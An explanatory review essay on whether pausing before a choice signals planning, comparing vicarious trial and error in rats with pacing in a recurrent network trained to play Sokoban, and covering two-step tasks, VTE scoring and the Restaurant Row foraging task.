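# Pausing before acting as evidence of planning in rats and in trained networks

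## What planning means and why a pause might reveal it

An animal, person or machine plans when it considers possible courses of action, predicts where each would lead, and uses those predictions to choose what to do now. Because this process is hidden, researchers look for outward signs of it. One candidate is a pause just before a choice.

A rat running a maze will sometimes stop where the path forks and turn its head towards one arm, then the other, before setting off. Psychologists call this vicarious trial and error, or VTE. Edward Tolman saw it in rats choosing between a black door that led to a reward and a white door that led to an empty room. *A Robotic Approach to Understanding the Role and the Mechanism* recounts that the head movements became more frequent as the rats began to learn and less frequent once their performance had settled.

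Something similar happens in Sokoban, a computer game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto targets. The player can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a network trained on the game sometimes walks in a circle before it touches any box, even though each step incurs a small penalty. They call this pacing.

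The pauses that rats and trained networks make before acting both look wasteful. One proposed explanation for both is that the time is spent looking ahead, but many other processes also take time.

### What counts as planning

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied the same kind of Sokoban network and set three conditions for planning that also apply to animals. The agent (anything that selects actions) must form plans, which are sequences of possible future actions. It must evaluate those plans by predicting their consequences. And the plans must influence what it does.

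Each condition rules out something that could be mistaken for planning. Suppose a rat at a fork has brain activity that traces the left arm. If the activity only repeats the last run, the rat has not formed a plan. If it traces a future route but nothing in the brain registers whether food lies at the end, the rat has not evaluated that route. And if the rat had settled on the right arm before the activity began, the plan did not influence its choice.

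Other definitions are similar. In classical artificial intelligence, planning is a search for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026), in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, define planning as mentally simulating the consequences of possible courses of action and selecting the one with the highest expected value. Reinforcement learning researchers, who study how to train agents by reward, have usually also required an explicit world model, a component that predicts what state follows from what action and can therefore produce rollouts, or imagined sequences of states and actions. Bush and colleagues drop that requirement. The agent must still predict consequences, but any part of it may do so.

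Taufeeque and colleagues draw a different distinction, between a plan, which is just a sequence of future actions, and search, which means generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. By these definitions, a network could represent a plan in its activity without ever having compared it with another. Much of the disagreement about trained networks is about whether that would be enough to count as planning.

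The rival to planning is a learned policy, a mapping from situation to action that past training fixed and that needs no look-ahead when used. Its animal counterpart is a habit. Policies of this kind can grow out of a very simple rule. After each action, the learner nudges its stored value for that action towards the reward it got:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

The term in brackets is the prediction error. The rule doesn't record *what* the reward was or which state produced it. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) contrast this kind of learning, which they call model-free, with model-based control. Model-free learning is quick to use and takes little computation, but it discards information. Model-based control plans with a predictive model of what actions lead to. This takes more computation, but when the world changes,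 the model can be used to work out the consequences for every other choice at once, without new experience of each.

The label "model-free" causes confusion because psychology and machine learning use it differently. Psychologists generally use it for habit-like behaviour. In machine learning, it means that engineers built an agent without an explicit world model, regardless of what the agent learned to compute during training. Bush and colleagues can therefore argue, without contradiction, that a model-free agent learned to plan.

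### Why planning should take time

An agent with *K* options at each of *N* steps faces *K* to the power *N* possible sequences. A rat with two forks ahead of it has four, while a Sokoban player with four possible moves has 1,048,576 when looking only ten steps ahead. No brain or small network can go through that many. Even a heavily pruned search has to simulate some steps, and in a brain each step takes time, whereas a habit needs only a single look-up. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that human brain recordings show fast sequences with 40 to 200 milliseconds between simulated steps, and a slower process that takes about 800 milliseconds per state.

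Deliberation, which is planning at the moment of choice, should be slower than habit. Hasz and Redish (2018) review evidence consistent with this in *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats*. Rats new to a task pause and look around at choice points, while practised rats run through the same points along nearly identical paths.

The inference is weaker than it looks, even in this direction. Kuperwajs and colleagues point out that the standard models of planning and habit predict choices, not response times; the speed difference comes from assumptions about how a brain would implement the models. Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *A new theory of planning* (2025) describes a rival proposal in which circuits of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, fill in a plan from partial input, much as the brain completes a half-seen object. If something like this is right,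 a plan with more steps need not take a longer pause. Planning can also happen when a reward arrives or during rest between trials, so a fast choice may rely on look-ahead done earlier.

In artificial agents, the link between time and computation depends on the design. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) separates agents that compute a complete solution before acting from agents that alternate between acting and observing. A language-model agent can run any number of internal computations between two actions, and none of them appear in the record of its interaction with the environment. The Sokoban network gets exactly three rounds of computation per move, so on its own it can get more only by making more moves. Experimenters can also give it extra rounds without using up moves by holding it still at the start of a level, and they call these thinking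 steps.

### Other reasons to pause

Harder decisions usually take longer, but Shadlen and Shohamy (2016) observe in *Decision Making and Sequential Sampling from Memory* that this does not show what takes up the time. The brain may be recalling memories one after another until they favour an option, without considering any future route.

A pausing animal may also be gathering information. Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012), in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, moved a reward around a maze and counted vicarious trial and error (VTE), in which a rat pauses and looks toward its options. Rats with an intact hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory and navigation, showed more VTE before they had found the reward's current location than on repeat trials afterwards. They could have been planning, or they could have been looking for cues because they did not yet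 know where the food was.

A pause can also come from indecision between options of nearly equal worth. *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation* reports that people moving through a virtual world paused longer and turned further when an offer was close to their threshold for accepting it. The paper interprets this as a search through future states, but slow competition between two stored values would produce the same delay. Similar delays occur even in very simple choices with no route to work out. In *Learning to Choose*, rats took a median of 625 milliseconds to respond when two familiar stimuli appeared together and 521 milliseconds when one appeared alone.

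Conflict can produce movement that looks much like VTE. In *A Corticothalamic Circuit Trades off Speed for Safety during Decision-Making*, eight thirsty mice learned to run along a track for sugar water. The floor of the goal box was then electrified, and the mice began to shuttle back and forth between the two ends of the track. They may well have been recalling both the sugar and the shock, but conflicting urges to approach and avoid the goal box are enough to explain the shuttling.

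The last case is a delay in starting a movement after the choice has been made. In *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex*, monkeys about to reach for one target sometimes saw a second appear at the last moment and ignored it. Their reaches still started late, by a median of 21 milliseconds in one dataset. The experimenters suspected that the monkeys had briefly re-planned, so they checked with a decoder, a statistical procedure that estimates a variable (here the monkey's choice) from recorded neural activity. On the slow trials the decoded choice never wavered, so the monkeys were hesitating to carry out a decision they had already made.

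### Tests that do not depend on a pause

If a pause is ambiguous, researchers can ignore timing and test whether choices change in ways that only look-ahead would explain. The traditional gold standard is outcome devaluation, which Akam and colleagues describe. An animal learns to press one lever for food pellets of one flavour and another lever for a second flavour. Away from the levers, the experimenter makes one flavour unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness. The levers then return but deliver nothing, so the animal cannot learn new values by pressing. An animal that represents what each lever leads to will avoid the one for the devalued flavour, while an animal that relies on the stored values of past presses will treat the levers alike. The second lever serves as a control, because illness might put the animal off pressing in general. Animals usually pass this test early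 in training and can fail it after long practice, which is the main evidence that planning gives way to habit.

A detour test changes the route to an outcome, whereas devaluation changes the outcome's value. The experimenter blocks a familiar path and watches what the animal does next. An animal with a map of the maze can take the best remaining path at once, while one with only a habit has to unlearn the old turn by trial and error. A good design blocks a stretch shared by the two shortest routes, so that an animal that merely falls back on its second-favourite route runs into the block again. In related work, Tolman found that rats could use what they had learned while exploring freely to reach goals efficiently.

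Both tests yield few informative choices per animal because the surprise wears off, while the two-step task yields hundreds. On each trial, a person picks action A or B. A usually leads to one situation (room 1) and B to another (room 2), but on a random 30% of trials the links swap. The person then makes a second choice in that room, which may bring a reward, and the chances of reward change gradually over time.

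The rare trials distinguish a planner from a simple model-free learner. Suppose A leads, unusually, to room 2, and room 2 gives a reward. The model-free learner credits A and tends to repeat it. The planner now values room 2 more and tends to switch to B, which usually leads there. A planner values A as the chance that A leads to room 1 times the value of room 1, plus the chance that it leads to room 2 times the value of room 2. If each action leads to its usual room 80% of the time, and rooms 1 and 2 give rewards on 80% and 20% of visits respectively, the value of A is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the value of B is 0.32.

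Hasz and Redish built the task as a maze with two forks in a row, where each option meant a wait for food. Seven rats ran 26,481 laps. A purely model-based account fitted their choices better than a purely model-free one, and a mixture fitted better than either, which is also the usual finding in people. Vicarious trial and error (VTE), in which a rat pauses and looks back and forth between options, increased at the second fork only after an unexpected transition.

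An agent acting from habit can pass this test. Akam and colleagues simulated an agent that does not look ahead and treats the last trial as a cue. It learns four fixed responses: it chooses A after a reward in room 1, B after no reward in room 1, B after a reward in room 2, and A after no reward in room 2. The table gives each agent's tendency after a trial on which it chose A.

| What happened after A | Simple model-free learner | Planner | Habit with the last trial as cue |
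|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 (common), reward | A | A | A |
| Room 1 (common), no reward | B | B | B |
| Room 2 (rare), reward | A | B | B |
| Room 2 (rare), no reward | B | A | A |

The last two columns match. A second agent, which estimates which room is currently better and maps that estimate straight to an action, also behaves much like a planner. These agents are a particular concern for animal experiments. In the original task, planning hardly improves performance. An optimised planner earned a reward on 55.7% of simulated trials and a simple model-free learner on 55.8%. In a simplified version with the sharper contrasts that animals need, the figures were 64.9% and 59.4%. But the habit-like agents also beat the simple learner in that version, so a heavily trained animal has a strong incentive to adopt their strategy.

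Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, ran into this problem in mice. Over 181,323 trials from 18 animals, choices alone could not distinguish planning from inferring which port was better and then choosing by a habit-like mapping. Recordings of dopamine, a chemical signal that tracks prediction errors, helped. A reward at one port lowered the dopamine response when the other port came up on the next trial, as if the mice understood that when one port was good the other was bad. Standard model-based learning does not predict this, because it values each port separately. A planner with a better model of the task would predict it, so the result is stronger evidence against the textbook planner than against planning in general.

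A fixed rule from rewarded room to action can look like planning. One way to tell them apart is to occasionally reverse which action leads to which room, as in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*. The fixed rule then stops working, while a planner only has to update its model. Conversely, Kuperwajs and colleagues cite work arguing that choices that seem model-free can come from people who plan with a mistaken idea of the task.

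### Looking inside during the pause

Because behaviour leaves so much room for argument, researchers record activity inside the rat or network while it pauses. In rats they mostly record place cells, hippocampal neurons that each fire mainly when the animal is in one location. A decoder can estimate which location the activity of many place cells represents. Sometimes the rat is not at that location, and researchers then call the activity a non-local representation. One of its two main forms is the theta sequence, or sweep, which occurs within a single cycle of theta, a hippocampal rhythm whose cycles last about an eighth of a second. During the cycle, place cells fire in an order that traces a short path, usually running ahead of the rat. At a choice point, sweeps can run down the maze arms the rat might take.

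Replay, the other form, is a faster sequence that occurs during a brief burst of activity called a sharp-wave ripple, mostly while the animal is still. It can run forward or in reverse (Patai and Spiers, 2021). The review *Awake replay* finds only marginal evidence that replay guides the choice at hand and favours a role in learning for later use.

The Sokoban player is a recurrent neural network, made of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Part of its activity carries over from each step to the next, which makes a pause useful because the network can keep computing while the board stays the same. In place of a decoder, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that reads a variable such as "the direction in which a box will leave this square" from the network's activity. A probe may find information that the network never uses, so experimenters also need to change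 the activity, in a network or a brain, and see whether behaviour changes as predicted.

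## Why rats pause at choice points: planning, uncertainty or conflict

Yerkes described animals looking from side to side at a choice point as early as 1907. In 1931 Muenzinger and Gentry reported the behaviour in white rats learning to tell tones apart, and in 1938 Muenzinger named it vicarious trial and error (VTE). The name implies a theory, which Tolman also held, that the rat tries each path in its head instead of walking it. *The hippocampus and exploration* recounts that Tolman saw VTE rise and then fall during learning, after a first phase in which the rat chooses more or less at random and shows no VTE.

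Miles, Mullins and Mizumori (2024), in *Flexible decision-making is related to strategy learning, vicarious trial and error*, report that by 1930 Gentry had found some rats that showed VTE constantly and never learned the task, and others that performed exceptionally well and never stopped showing it. Gentry explained the same movement in two ways, suggesting that the poor performers had never really learned what to do, while the good ones were still deliberating.

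Spence and Bower later preferred to explain the head movements as a response to cues at the choice point, with no imagination involved. The idea of an inner search came back after 2007, when recordings from rats at a choice point showed place-cell activity representing locations ahead of the animal. A. David Redish, a neuroscientist at the University of Minnesota, argued in a 2016 review that vicarious trial and error (VTE) is a sign of deliberation, and most researchers now treat it as one. *A Machine Learning Approach for Detecting Vicarious Trial and Error Behaviors* (Miles, Kidder and colleagues, 2021) makes the more cautious claim that VTE may be related to deliberation without being the same thing.

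### How researchers score a head turn

Most laboratories use a measure from Redish's group, and *Representational changes of latent strategies in rat medial prefrontal cortex* sets out the steps. A camera tracks the rat's position. Software works out the direction of movement, φ, at each moment of the pass through the choice point, then adds up every change in direction, ignoring whether it was to the left or the right:

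IdPhi = sum of |φ now − φ a moment ago|

Suppose a rat turns smoothly 90 degrees left into an arm. Its score is 90 degrees. Another rat that swings 45 degrees left, 90 degrees right, 90 degrees left and then another 45 degrees left into the same arm scores 270 degrees, although it ends up facing the same way.

The last step is to standardise the score within each session:

zIdPhi = (IdPhi − session average) ÷ session standard deviation

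Laboratories use different rules to decide which passes count as VTE. *The Road Not Taken* counts a pass as VTE when zIdPhi is above 0.5. *Early Failures Benefit Subsequent Task Performance* fits a bell curve to the lower part of the scores and counts a pass as VTE if its score lies beyond the curve's 5% level. *BehaviorDEPOT is a simple, flexible tool for automated behavioral detection* does not use the summed angle. It requires at least 0.6 seconds in the choice zone and at least one head turn, because those values agreed best with human observers. These rules may not pick out the same laps. Redish's group conceded that zIdPhi gives no sharp boundary between VTE and other passes, which is why Miles and colleagues trained classifiers on several features of the path, including its shape and duration.

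Standardising removes differences between rats and sessions, as intended, but it also makes each score relative to the rat's other laps in that session. If a rat turned its head twice as much on every lap of a session, its standardised scores would not change. The measure is therefore much better for identifying the laps with the most VTE than for estimating how much VTE a rat produced overall.

The score can also miss a pause, because a rat that stops and stares straight ahead may add little to its summed angle. *The ventral midline thalamus coordinates prefrontal–hippocampal neural synchrony* uses the term VTE both for rats that sweep their heads and for rats that simply stop, and the study used two separate methods to detect both.

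Even a perfect score would describe only the rat's movement. A rat can trace the same path whether it is imagining both arms, looking for a landmark or correcting a wrong start. Better classifiers don't help with this, because researchers test them against the ratings of people who are also judging the movement.

### Rival explanations and the timing each predicts

Since the movement looks the same under every explanation, researchers have compared *when* it should occur.

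| Explanation | What the rat is doing | When VTE should be most common |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Finding out how the maze works today | On the first laps, with a sharp drop afterwards |
| Conditioned orienting | Turning towards cues that it associates with food | When food follows the cues quickly |
| Near-equal values | Waiting for one of two similar values to win | When the options are worth about the same |
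| Search and evaluation | Imagining each path and judging where it leads | When the rat has to change what it does, even in a familiar maze |
| Information seeking | Recalling past visits to reduce uncertainty | Early on, after the reward moves, and where a mistake is costly |

Only search and evaluation is planning in the full sense. A rat could recall past visits without imagining a future route, and the other three explanations don't require it to look ahead.

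### A test with adjustable delays

Experimenters at the University of Minnesota compared the first four explanations using a T-shaped maze. One arm gave a single food pellet after one second. The other gave three pellets after a wait that started at between 1 and 30 seconds. Each visit to the three-pellet arm lengthened its wait by a second, and each visit to the one-pellet arm shortened it by a second. A rat could therefore adjust the wait by choosing the same side twice in a row, or hold it steady by alternating.

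Eleven rats chose roughly as economic theory would recommend, in three phases that the experimenters called investigation, titration and exploitation. They first sampled both sides. Then, mostly between laps 10 and 30, they repeated one side until the wait was close to a preferred length, on average 7.4 seconds. For the rest of the session they mostly alternated sides. In a companion experiment with four rats, the preferred wait grew with the number of pellets on offer, so the rats were trading food against time.

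Over 273 sessions and about 26,700 laps, VTE scores were high when a rat repeated a side and low when it alternated, in every phase. Whether the lap was a repeat accounted for 24% of the variation in scores, while how far into the session it came accounted for 9.5%.

If VTE reflects exploration, it should drop sharply once the rat has sampled both sides. VTE scores did fall, but gradually, and they rose again whenever a rat repeated a side late in the session. The conditioned orienting explanation predicts more VTE when the wait is short, but the rats showed more when it was long. If near-equal values cause VTE, it should peak around the preferred wait, where the two sides are worth about the same to the rat, but it was less common there. The experimenters concluded that search and evaluation fitted the results best.

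The case against near-equal values as a cause of pausing is the weakest of the three. By the time the two sides were worth the same, a rat had usually run dozens of laps and could alternate out of habit without comparing them. The experimenters suggested this as a reason why people, unlike the rats, look back and forth more when choosing between snacks they like equally. The snack pairs changed from trial to trial, so people could not rely on a routine.

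Conflict is harder to rule out as an explanation for the pauses. Rats tend to alternate between places without any training, so going back to the same side means overriding a preference. VTE was most common on single repeats in the middle of a run of alternation, where that preference would be strongest. The experimenters suggested that the rats were deliberating to resolve this conflict, but two competing urges could produce the same hesitation without the rat imagining any future. The score also makes it hard to tell these explanations apart, because a rat that starts to alternate out of habit and then turns back will score high whatever made it turn back.

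Two other results have the same ambiguity. In Hasz and Redish's two-fork maze, where surprises raised VTE at the second fork, VTE at the first fork decreased as rats repeated a choice. *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation* found more pausing and turning when people acted against their own preferences, such as by skipping an offer they would normally value. In each case, a routine or preference has to give way. Thinking ahead is useful then, but two responses also compete, so the pausing could reflect planning or conflict.

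Researchers now use VTE as a measure in other studies, so it matters which reading is right. Breton, Seeland and Redish (2015), in *Aging impairs deliberation and behavioral flexibility in inter-temporal choice*, ran the adjustable-delay task with rats aged 5 months, 9 months and over 27 months. Their use of "deliberation" in the title is justified only to the extent that VTE indicates deliberation.

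### Pausing to gather information from memory

Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues (2016), in *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error*, proposed that a rat pauses for the same reason it might sniff around a corner, except that it is searching its memory. Active inference is a theory in which an agent chooses actions both for the outcomes it prefers and for what it will learn:

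value of a course of action = expected reward + expected information gain

Information gain here means how much the agent expects an observation to change its beliefs, measured as the divergence between its beliefs before and after the observation.

The simulated rat in the first experiment has to find food in the left or right arm of a T-maze. It has 14 possible courses of action. Some go straight to an arm, and others begin with one or two imagined visits, which carry a small penalty. An imagined visit returns a memory that matches the true location of the food 85% of the time.

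A calculation with that figure shows why the pauses should disappear. If the rat thinks left and right are equally likely, one imagined visit gives it about 0.39 bits of information (a bit settles one evenly balanced yes-or-no question). If it is already 95% sure of the left arm, the visit gives it about 0.08 bits. Even a memory that pointed to the right would leave it 77% sure of the left, so it would make the same choice either way, and pausing would only delay it.

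As expected, the simulated rat used imagined visits for the first few trials and then stopped, averaged over 1,000 runs. When the food moved on trial 11, the rat went to the wrong arm, and the imagined visits resumed on the next trial. With three arms instead of two, the imagined visits declined quickly but never quite stopped. Pezzulo and colleagues also expect more VTE where a mistake has serious consequences. They cite experiments in mazes with several forks, where rats showed VTE only at the last fork, where a wrong turn meant restarting the maze.

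This account gives uncertainty a precise role and explains why VTE declines and later returns. It also weakens the link between pausing and planning. In the model, all behaviour comes from evaluating future courses of action, so a rat that runs straight through the choice point has also planned, and has concluded that consulting its memory isn't worth the time. Pausing is one of the actions a rat can choose by planning, so an observer can't infer from the absence of a pause whether the rat planned.

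The main weakness is how the model treats memory. In the model, an imagined visit works like a look at a real signpost that is right 85% of the time. But a real rat can only remember information it has already stored, so remembering can help it use that information but can't give it new evidence about where the food is now. Because the model treats imagining and looking alike, it would also predict the same pauses if the rat were looking at something in the room.

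### Rule switching and two kinds of VTE

In the most detailed recent behavioural study, Miles, Mullins and Mizumori trained 13 rats on a plus-shaped maze and analysed 40 sessions. A rat started from the north or south arm, in a nearly random order, and chose east or west. The rule was to always go east, always go west, or alternate between the two. It changed without warning three times a session, each time after the rat had got 12 of its last 15 choices right.

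The experimenters estimated when each rat had worked out the new rule. On every trial, they compared its recent choices with those it would have made by following each rule perfectly, giving more weight to the latest choices. This produced a likelihood for each rule. They defined the learning point as the trial from which the correct rule remained the most likely until the end of the block.

VTE occurred on roughly one trial in seven. It was more common than average from three trials before the learning point to one trial after it, and less common from the ninth to the fifteenth trial after it. Its frequency hardly changed around the time the experimenters changed the rule, and it was no more common in the first ten trials of a block than in the last ten.

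This result is hard to explain if a missing reward triggers the pause. Pezzulo and colleagues' simulated rat resumed its imagined visits on the trial after the food moved, while these rats showed more VTE only when they were close to a solution. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the simulated rat's model allowed only two possible food locations, while the real rats had three rules to consider. Other experiments, including one by the same laboratory, did find more VTE soon after a switch.

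Miles, Mullins and Mizumori then gave each trial a flexibility score by adding up how much each strategy's likelihood had changed since the previous trial. If the likelihoods for east, west and alternation went from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7, the raw score would be 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. A high score means the rat's behaviour is shifting from one strategy to another, whether or not the new strategy is correct.

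The average standardised flexibility score was 0.60 for VTE that ended in a correct choice and −0.32 for VTE that ended in an error. Rats chose correctly more often when VTE occurred in a flexible period than in an inflexible one, by 23.5 percentage points. The experimenters inferred that there are two kinds of VTE. Deliberative VTE tends to accompany learning and correct choices. Indecisive VTE occurs when the rat's behaviour is inflexible and often precedes a mistake.

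There is good evidence that VTE occurs in different circumstances, but the labels are harder to justify. In 36 of the 40 sessions, more VTE trials ended in correct choices than in errors, but rats chose correctly on about 70% of all trials, so most sessions would have shown this pattern even if VTE were unrelated to success. Trials next to the learning point were automatically counted as flexible, and accuracy was rising there anyway. The 23.5-point difference comes from VTE trials alone, so it can't show that pausing helped without the same comparison for trials on which the rat ran straight through.

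Setting deliberation against uncertainty is also a problem, because uncertainty is a state and deliberation is one thing an animal might do about it. A rat that carefully imagines both arms while believing in the wrong rule will choose wrongly, and this analysis would probably classify its pause as indecision. The analysis could also mistake wavering for deliberation. Around the learning point, when a new rule is replacing an old one, competition between them could make the rat waver, but it would usually choose correctly because the new rule was already stronger. Bottoms, Miles and Mizumori (2025), in *Rhythmic modulation of dorsal hippocampus across distinct behavioral timescales during spatial set-shifting*, seem to accept the overlap, since they describe VTE as deliberative behaviour that reflects uncertainty.

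In recordings from three of the 13 rats, the beta rhythm (15 to 30 cycles a second) was stronger in the medial prefrontal cortex on trials with VTE than on trials without it. The experimenters did not compare the rhythm between deliberative and indecisive VTE, so the distinction between the two is based on behaviour.

### Are the rats just looking around?

A rat may turn its head to see what is on each side. Muenzinger and Gentry initially assumed this, but they gave up the assumption because rats continued to show VTE when the sensory cues on each side were the same and did not indicate where the reward was.

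The adjustable-delay task supports the view that rats don't pause at choice points just to gather sensory information. Rats could not see from the choice point how long the wait in each arm would be. A series of tones signalled the wait only after the rat had entered an arm. The side with the longer wait also varied between sessions, so no fixed landmark could mark it.

Looking around could have helped the rat in the plus-shaped maze, because the starting arm kept changing and the rat had to work out which way east was before it could follow any of the rules. But it had to do this on every trial of every block, which would not explain why VTE became more common around the learning point. Rats may pay more attention to landmarks just as they are discovering that landmarks matter, and the published analysis does not rule this out.

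When the cues themselves show which option is correct, rats have to look at them to choose. Bett and colleagues gave rats a visual discrimination task of this kind and found that adding a third option increased VTE. A third option adds a cue and a possible outcome, so VTE should increase whether rats pause to look at the cues or to consider the outcomes.

An unsure rat may look around even when there is nothing useful to see, so a useless look doesn't show that the rat was planning. Later readers took Muenzinger and Gentry's results to suggest that the rat was comparing its present situation with past experience, which is a claim about memory, not planning.

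### How far behaviour can take the argument

The timing of VTE is much more useful for ruling out simple explanations than for confirming search. VTE that returns late in a familiar session can't be just a reaction to a new maze, and VTE without useful cues can't be just cue gathering. But a pattern that search predicts may also have other causes. *A Robotic Approach to Understanding the Role and the Mechanism* describes robots built to test whether VTE could arise solely from a body's interaction with its surroundings. With some settings, the robots showed a lot of VTE early in learning and less later, as Tolman saw in rats, so this decline is weak evidence for an inner search.

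Search and conflict are the hardest pair of explanations to tell apart from behavior alone. Both predict a pause when the rat has to abandon an established response, and neither predicts that the pause will always end in the right choice. But if the rat is searching, some of its brain activity during the pause should represent places further along the arms, and some should represent the food it expects to find there. Two stored responses could compete without either kind of activity.

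## Restaurant Row: a foraging task that separates deciding from waiting

In most mazes, a rat that leaves the choice point has finished choosing. A foraging animal can also go after food and then give up on it. Redish's group designed the Restaurant Row task so that rats decide whether to pursue food in one place and whether to give up on it in another. Researchers can therefore measure hesitation before a choice separately from reconsideration after it.

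### One visit to a restaurant

A hungry rat or mouse runs laps of a track with four feeding sites, or restaurants, each serving a fixed flavour of pellet. It has one hour to earn its food for the day. *Differential processing of decision information in subregions of rodent medial prefrontal cortex* (Diehl, Redish and Rich, 2023) describes what happens on each visit. The rat first enters an offer zone, where a tone signals how long it would have to wait for the food. The delay is random, between 1 and 30 seconds, and a higher pitch means a longer wait. The countdown does not start in this zone, so the tone repeats every second at the same pitch. The rat can skip the offer and move on, or accept it by stepping into the wait zone, where the pitch falls every second until the food arrives. The rat can still quit during the countdown, but it then loses the offer and has to go on to the next restaurant.

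The restaurants differ in flavour but not in the amount of food, because a larger meal would take longer to eat and the animal is choosing how to spend its time. If it waits 25 seconds for a banana pellet, it can't spend those seconds at another restaurant.

Rats, mice and people all spend time in the offer zone, which is puzzling because the session lasts a fixed hour. Redish, Abram and colleagues (2022) point out in *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions* that an animal would do better to enter the wait zone immediately and decide there while the countdown runs.

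### Estimating a threshold

Rats tend to accept short delays for a given flavour and skip long ones, and the delay at which they switch is their threshold for that flavour. Suppose a rat gets ten chocolate offers. It accepts delays of 3, 7, 11, 14, 16 and 21 seconds and skips delays of 18, 19, 24 and 29 seconds. A cut-off of 17 seconds matches every choice except the 21-second offer. Any cut-off below 16 or above 18 seconds matches fewer choices, so 17 seconds is a good estimate of the threshold. Researchers usually fit an S-shaped curve to the choices and take the delay at which the rat is equally likely to accept or skip.

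They then use the threshold to put a value on each offer:

value = threshold − offered delay

An offer's value is the rat's threshold for that restaurant minus the wait. If a rat's threshold is 17 seconds for chocolate and 9 seconds for plain pellets, the tone for a 12-second wait signals an offer worth +5 at the chocolate restaurant and −3 at the plain one. In eight rats over 104 sessions, Diehl and Redish found that thresholds differed more between restaurants than from one day to the next, as expected if they reflect lasting tastes.

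Offers near the threshold should need the most deliberation because a small error in judging them would change the choice. A rat can accept an offer worth +12 after a rough estimate, but an offer worth +1 requires a careful one. However, the two options are worth about the same at the threshold, so a rat loses almost nothing by choosing wrongly, and an animal that took into account the time and effort of thinking might not deliberate there.

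### Where decisions slow down

*Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation* reviews earlier experiments in which rats and mice took longer and showed more VTE when an offer was near their threshold. Rats in the adjustable-delay task did the opposite, perhaps because they were alternating out of habit by the time the two sides were equally good. Restaurant Row supports that explanation, because its random delays prevent such a routine and the extra VTE appears. This result also makes near-equal values a serious candidate again for the cause of pausing.

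More recent measurements are less symmetrical. Diehl and colleagues found that rats usually decided within one to three seconds and accepted offers faster than they skipped them. Rats accepted better offers faster, but the correlation was only −0.30. Among accepted offers above the rat's threshold, value had no detectable relationship with decision time. Diehl and Redish suggest that rats accept by default and need a slower process to override that default and skip. If so, the pause before a skip could reflect either planning or conflict, as could pauses in other mazes.

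### Seventy days of practice

Pauses at a choice point usually become rarer as a rat masters a maze. *Mice learn to avoid regret* (Sweis, Thomas and Redish, 2018) reports a more complicated pattern in 31 mice that ran Restaurant Row every day for 70 days. Every delay was one second in the first week. The maximum delay then rose to 5 seconds, then to 15, and was 30 from day 18 onward.

While the delays were short, the mice decided faster and ran along more regular paths. On day 18 they began to accept almost every offer, including some they then abandoned during the wait, and they earned much less food. Over the next two weeks they recovered by running more laps and quitting bad offers sooner. During those weeks they took longer to skip offers, with more VTE, but still accepted offers quickly.

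From about day 32 the amount of food the mice earned no longer changed, but they shifted strategy, skipping more and quitting less. By day 70 the longest wait they would accept was about the longest they would complete. Sweis and colleagues describe this as a shift from foraging to deliberation and planning. However, the time and VTE on each skip had already levelled off by day 32. The average time in the offer zone kept rising because skips were slow decisions and the mice made more of them.

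VTE returned after weeks of practice, when the maze was no longer new, so exploration is unlikely to explain it. A fixed habit of skipping at high-pitched tones is also unlikely to explain it, because the habit should have become fast by then. But a learned response to skip could still have been slowed by a competing urge to approach the food. Skips were slowest at the mice's favourite restaurants, where that urge would have been strongest.

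### Does a missed bargain cause regret?

The late shift did not get the mice more food or reduce their running, so Sweis and colleagues proposed that the mice were learning to avoid regret. Regret means recognising that choosing differently would have turned out better, whereas disappointment requires only a bad outcome, whatever its cause.

Redish's group had looked for regret in 2014, in four rats on a version of the task with no separate offer zone. They examined occasions when a rat skipped a good offer and then met a bad one at the next restaurant. The rats tended to look back towards the restaurant they had just left. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex and the ventral striatum, two brain regions involved in judging rewards, resembled the activity seen when a rat entered that earlier restaurant. The rats were also more likely to accept the bad offer, and they ate the food in about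 15 seconds instead of the usual 25.

Two comparisons helped to separate regret from disappointment. In one, the rat had taken the good offer before meeting the bad one. It was then less likely to accept the bad offer, but it had also just eaten. In the other, the rat had rightly skipped a first offer that was also bad. This comparison controls better for hunger, but the difference in acceptance was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The evidence that the rats registered what they had missed therefore comes more from their backward looks and brain activity than from their choices. Those looks and that activity show that a rat can represent a place it has left, an ability that is useful for planning, although here it concerns the past.

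The mice provided many more cases. Sweis and colleagues compared what a mouse did after accepting and then quitting an offer with what it did after skipping one, matching the two for time spent. After quitting, the mice were more likely to accept the next offer, accepted it faster and left sooner after eating. These differences might not reflect regret, however. A quit always follows an acceptance, so a mouse in an impulsive mood might accept one offer too quickly and then do the same at the next restaurant. Matching the time spent does not rule this out.

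### Sunk costs begin after the choice

A sunk cost is something already spent that can't be recovered, such as time waited, so it should not affect a decision about what to do next. Redish and colleagues explain how the task tests whether it does. A rat might accept a 15-second offer and wait 5 seconds, and on another visit accept a 25-second offer for the same flavour and wait 15. Both times it has 10 seconds left to wait for the same food, so a rat that considers only the future should be equally likely to stay.

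Mice, rats and people were all more likely to stay the longer they had already waited. Time spent in the offer zone had no such effect, although it also used up the hour. Redish and colleagues infer that the two zones involve different decision processes and that time already spent affects the decision to stay only once the animal has committed.

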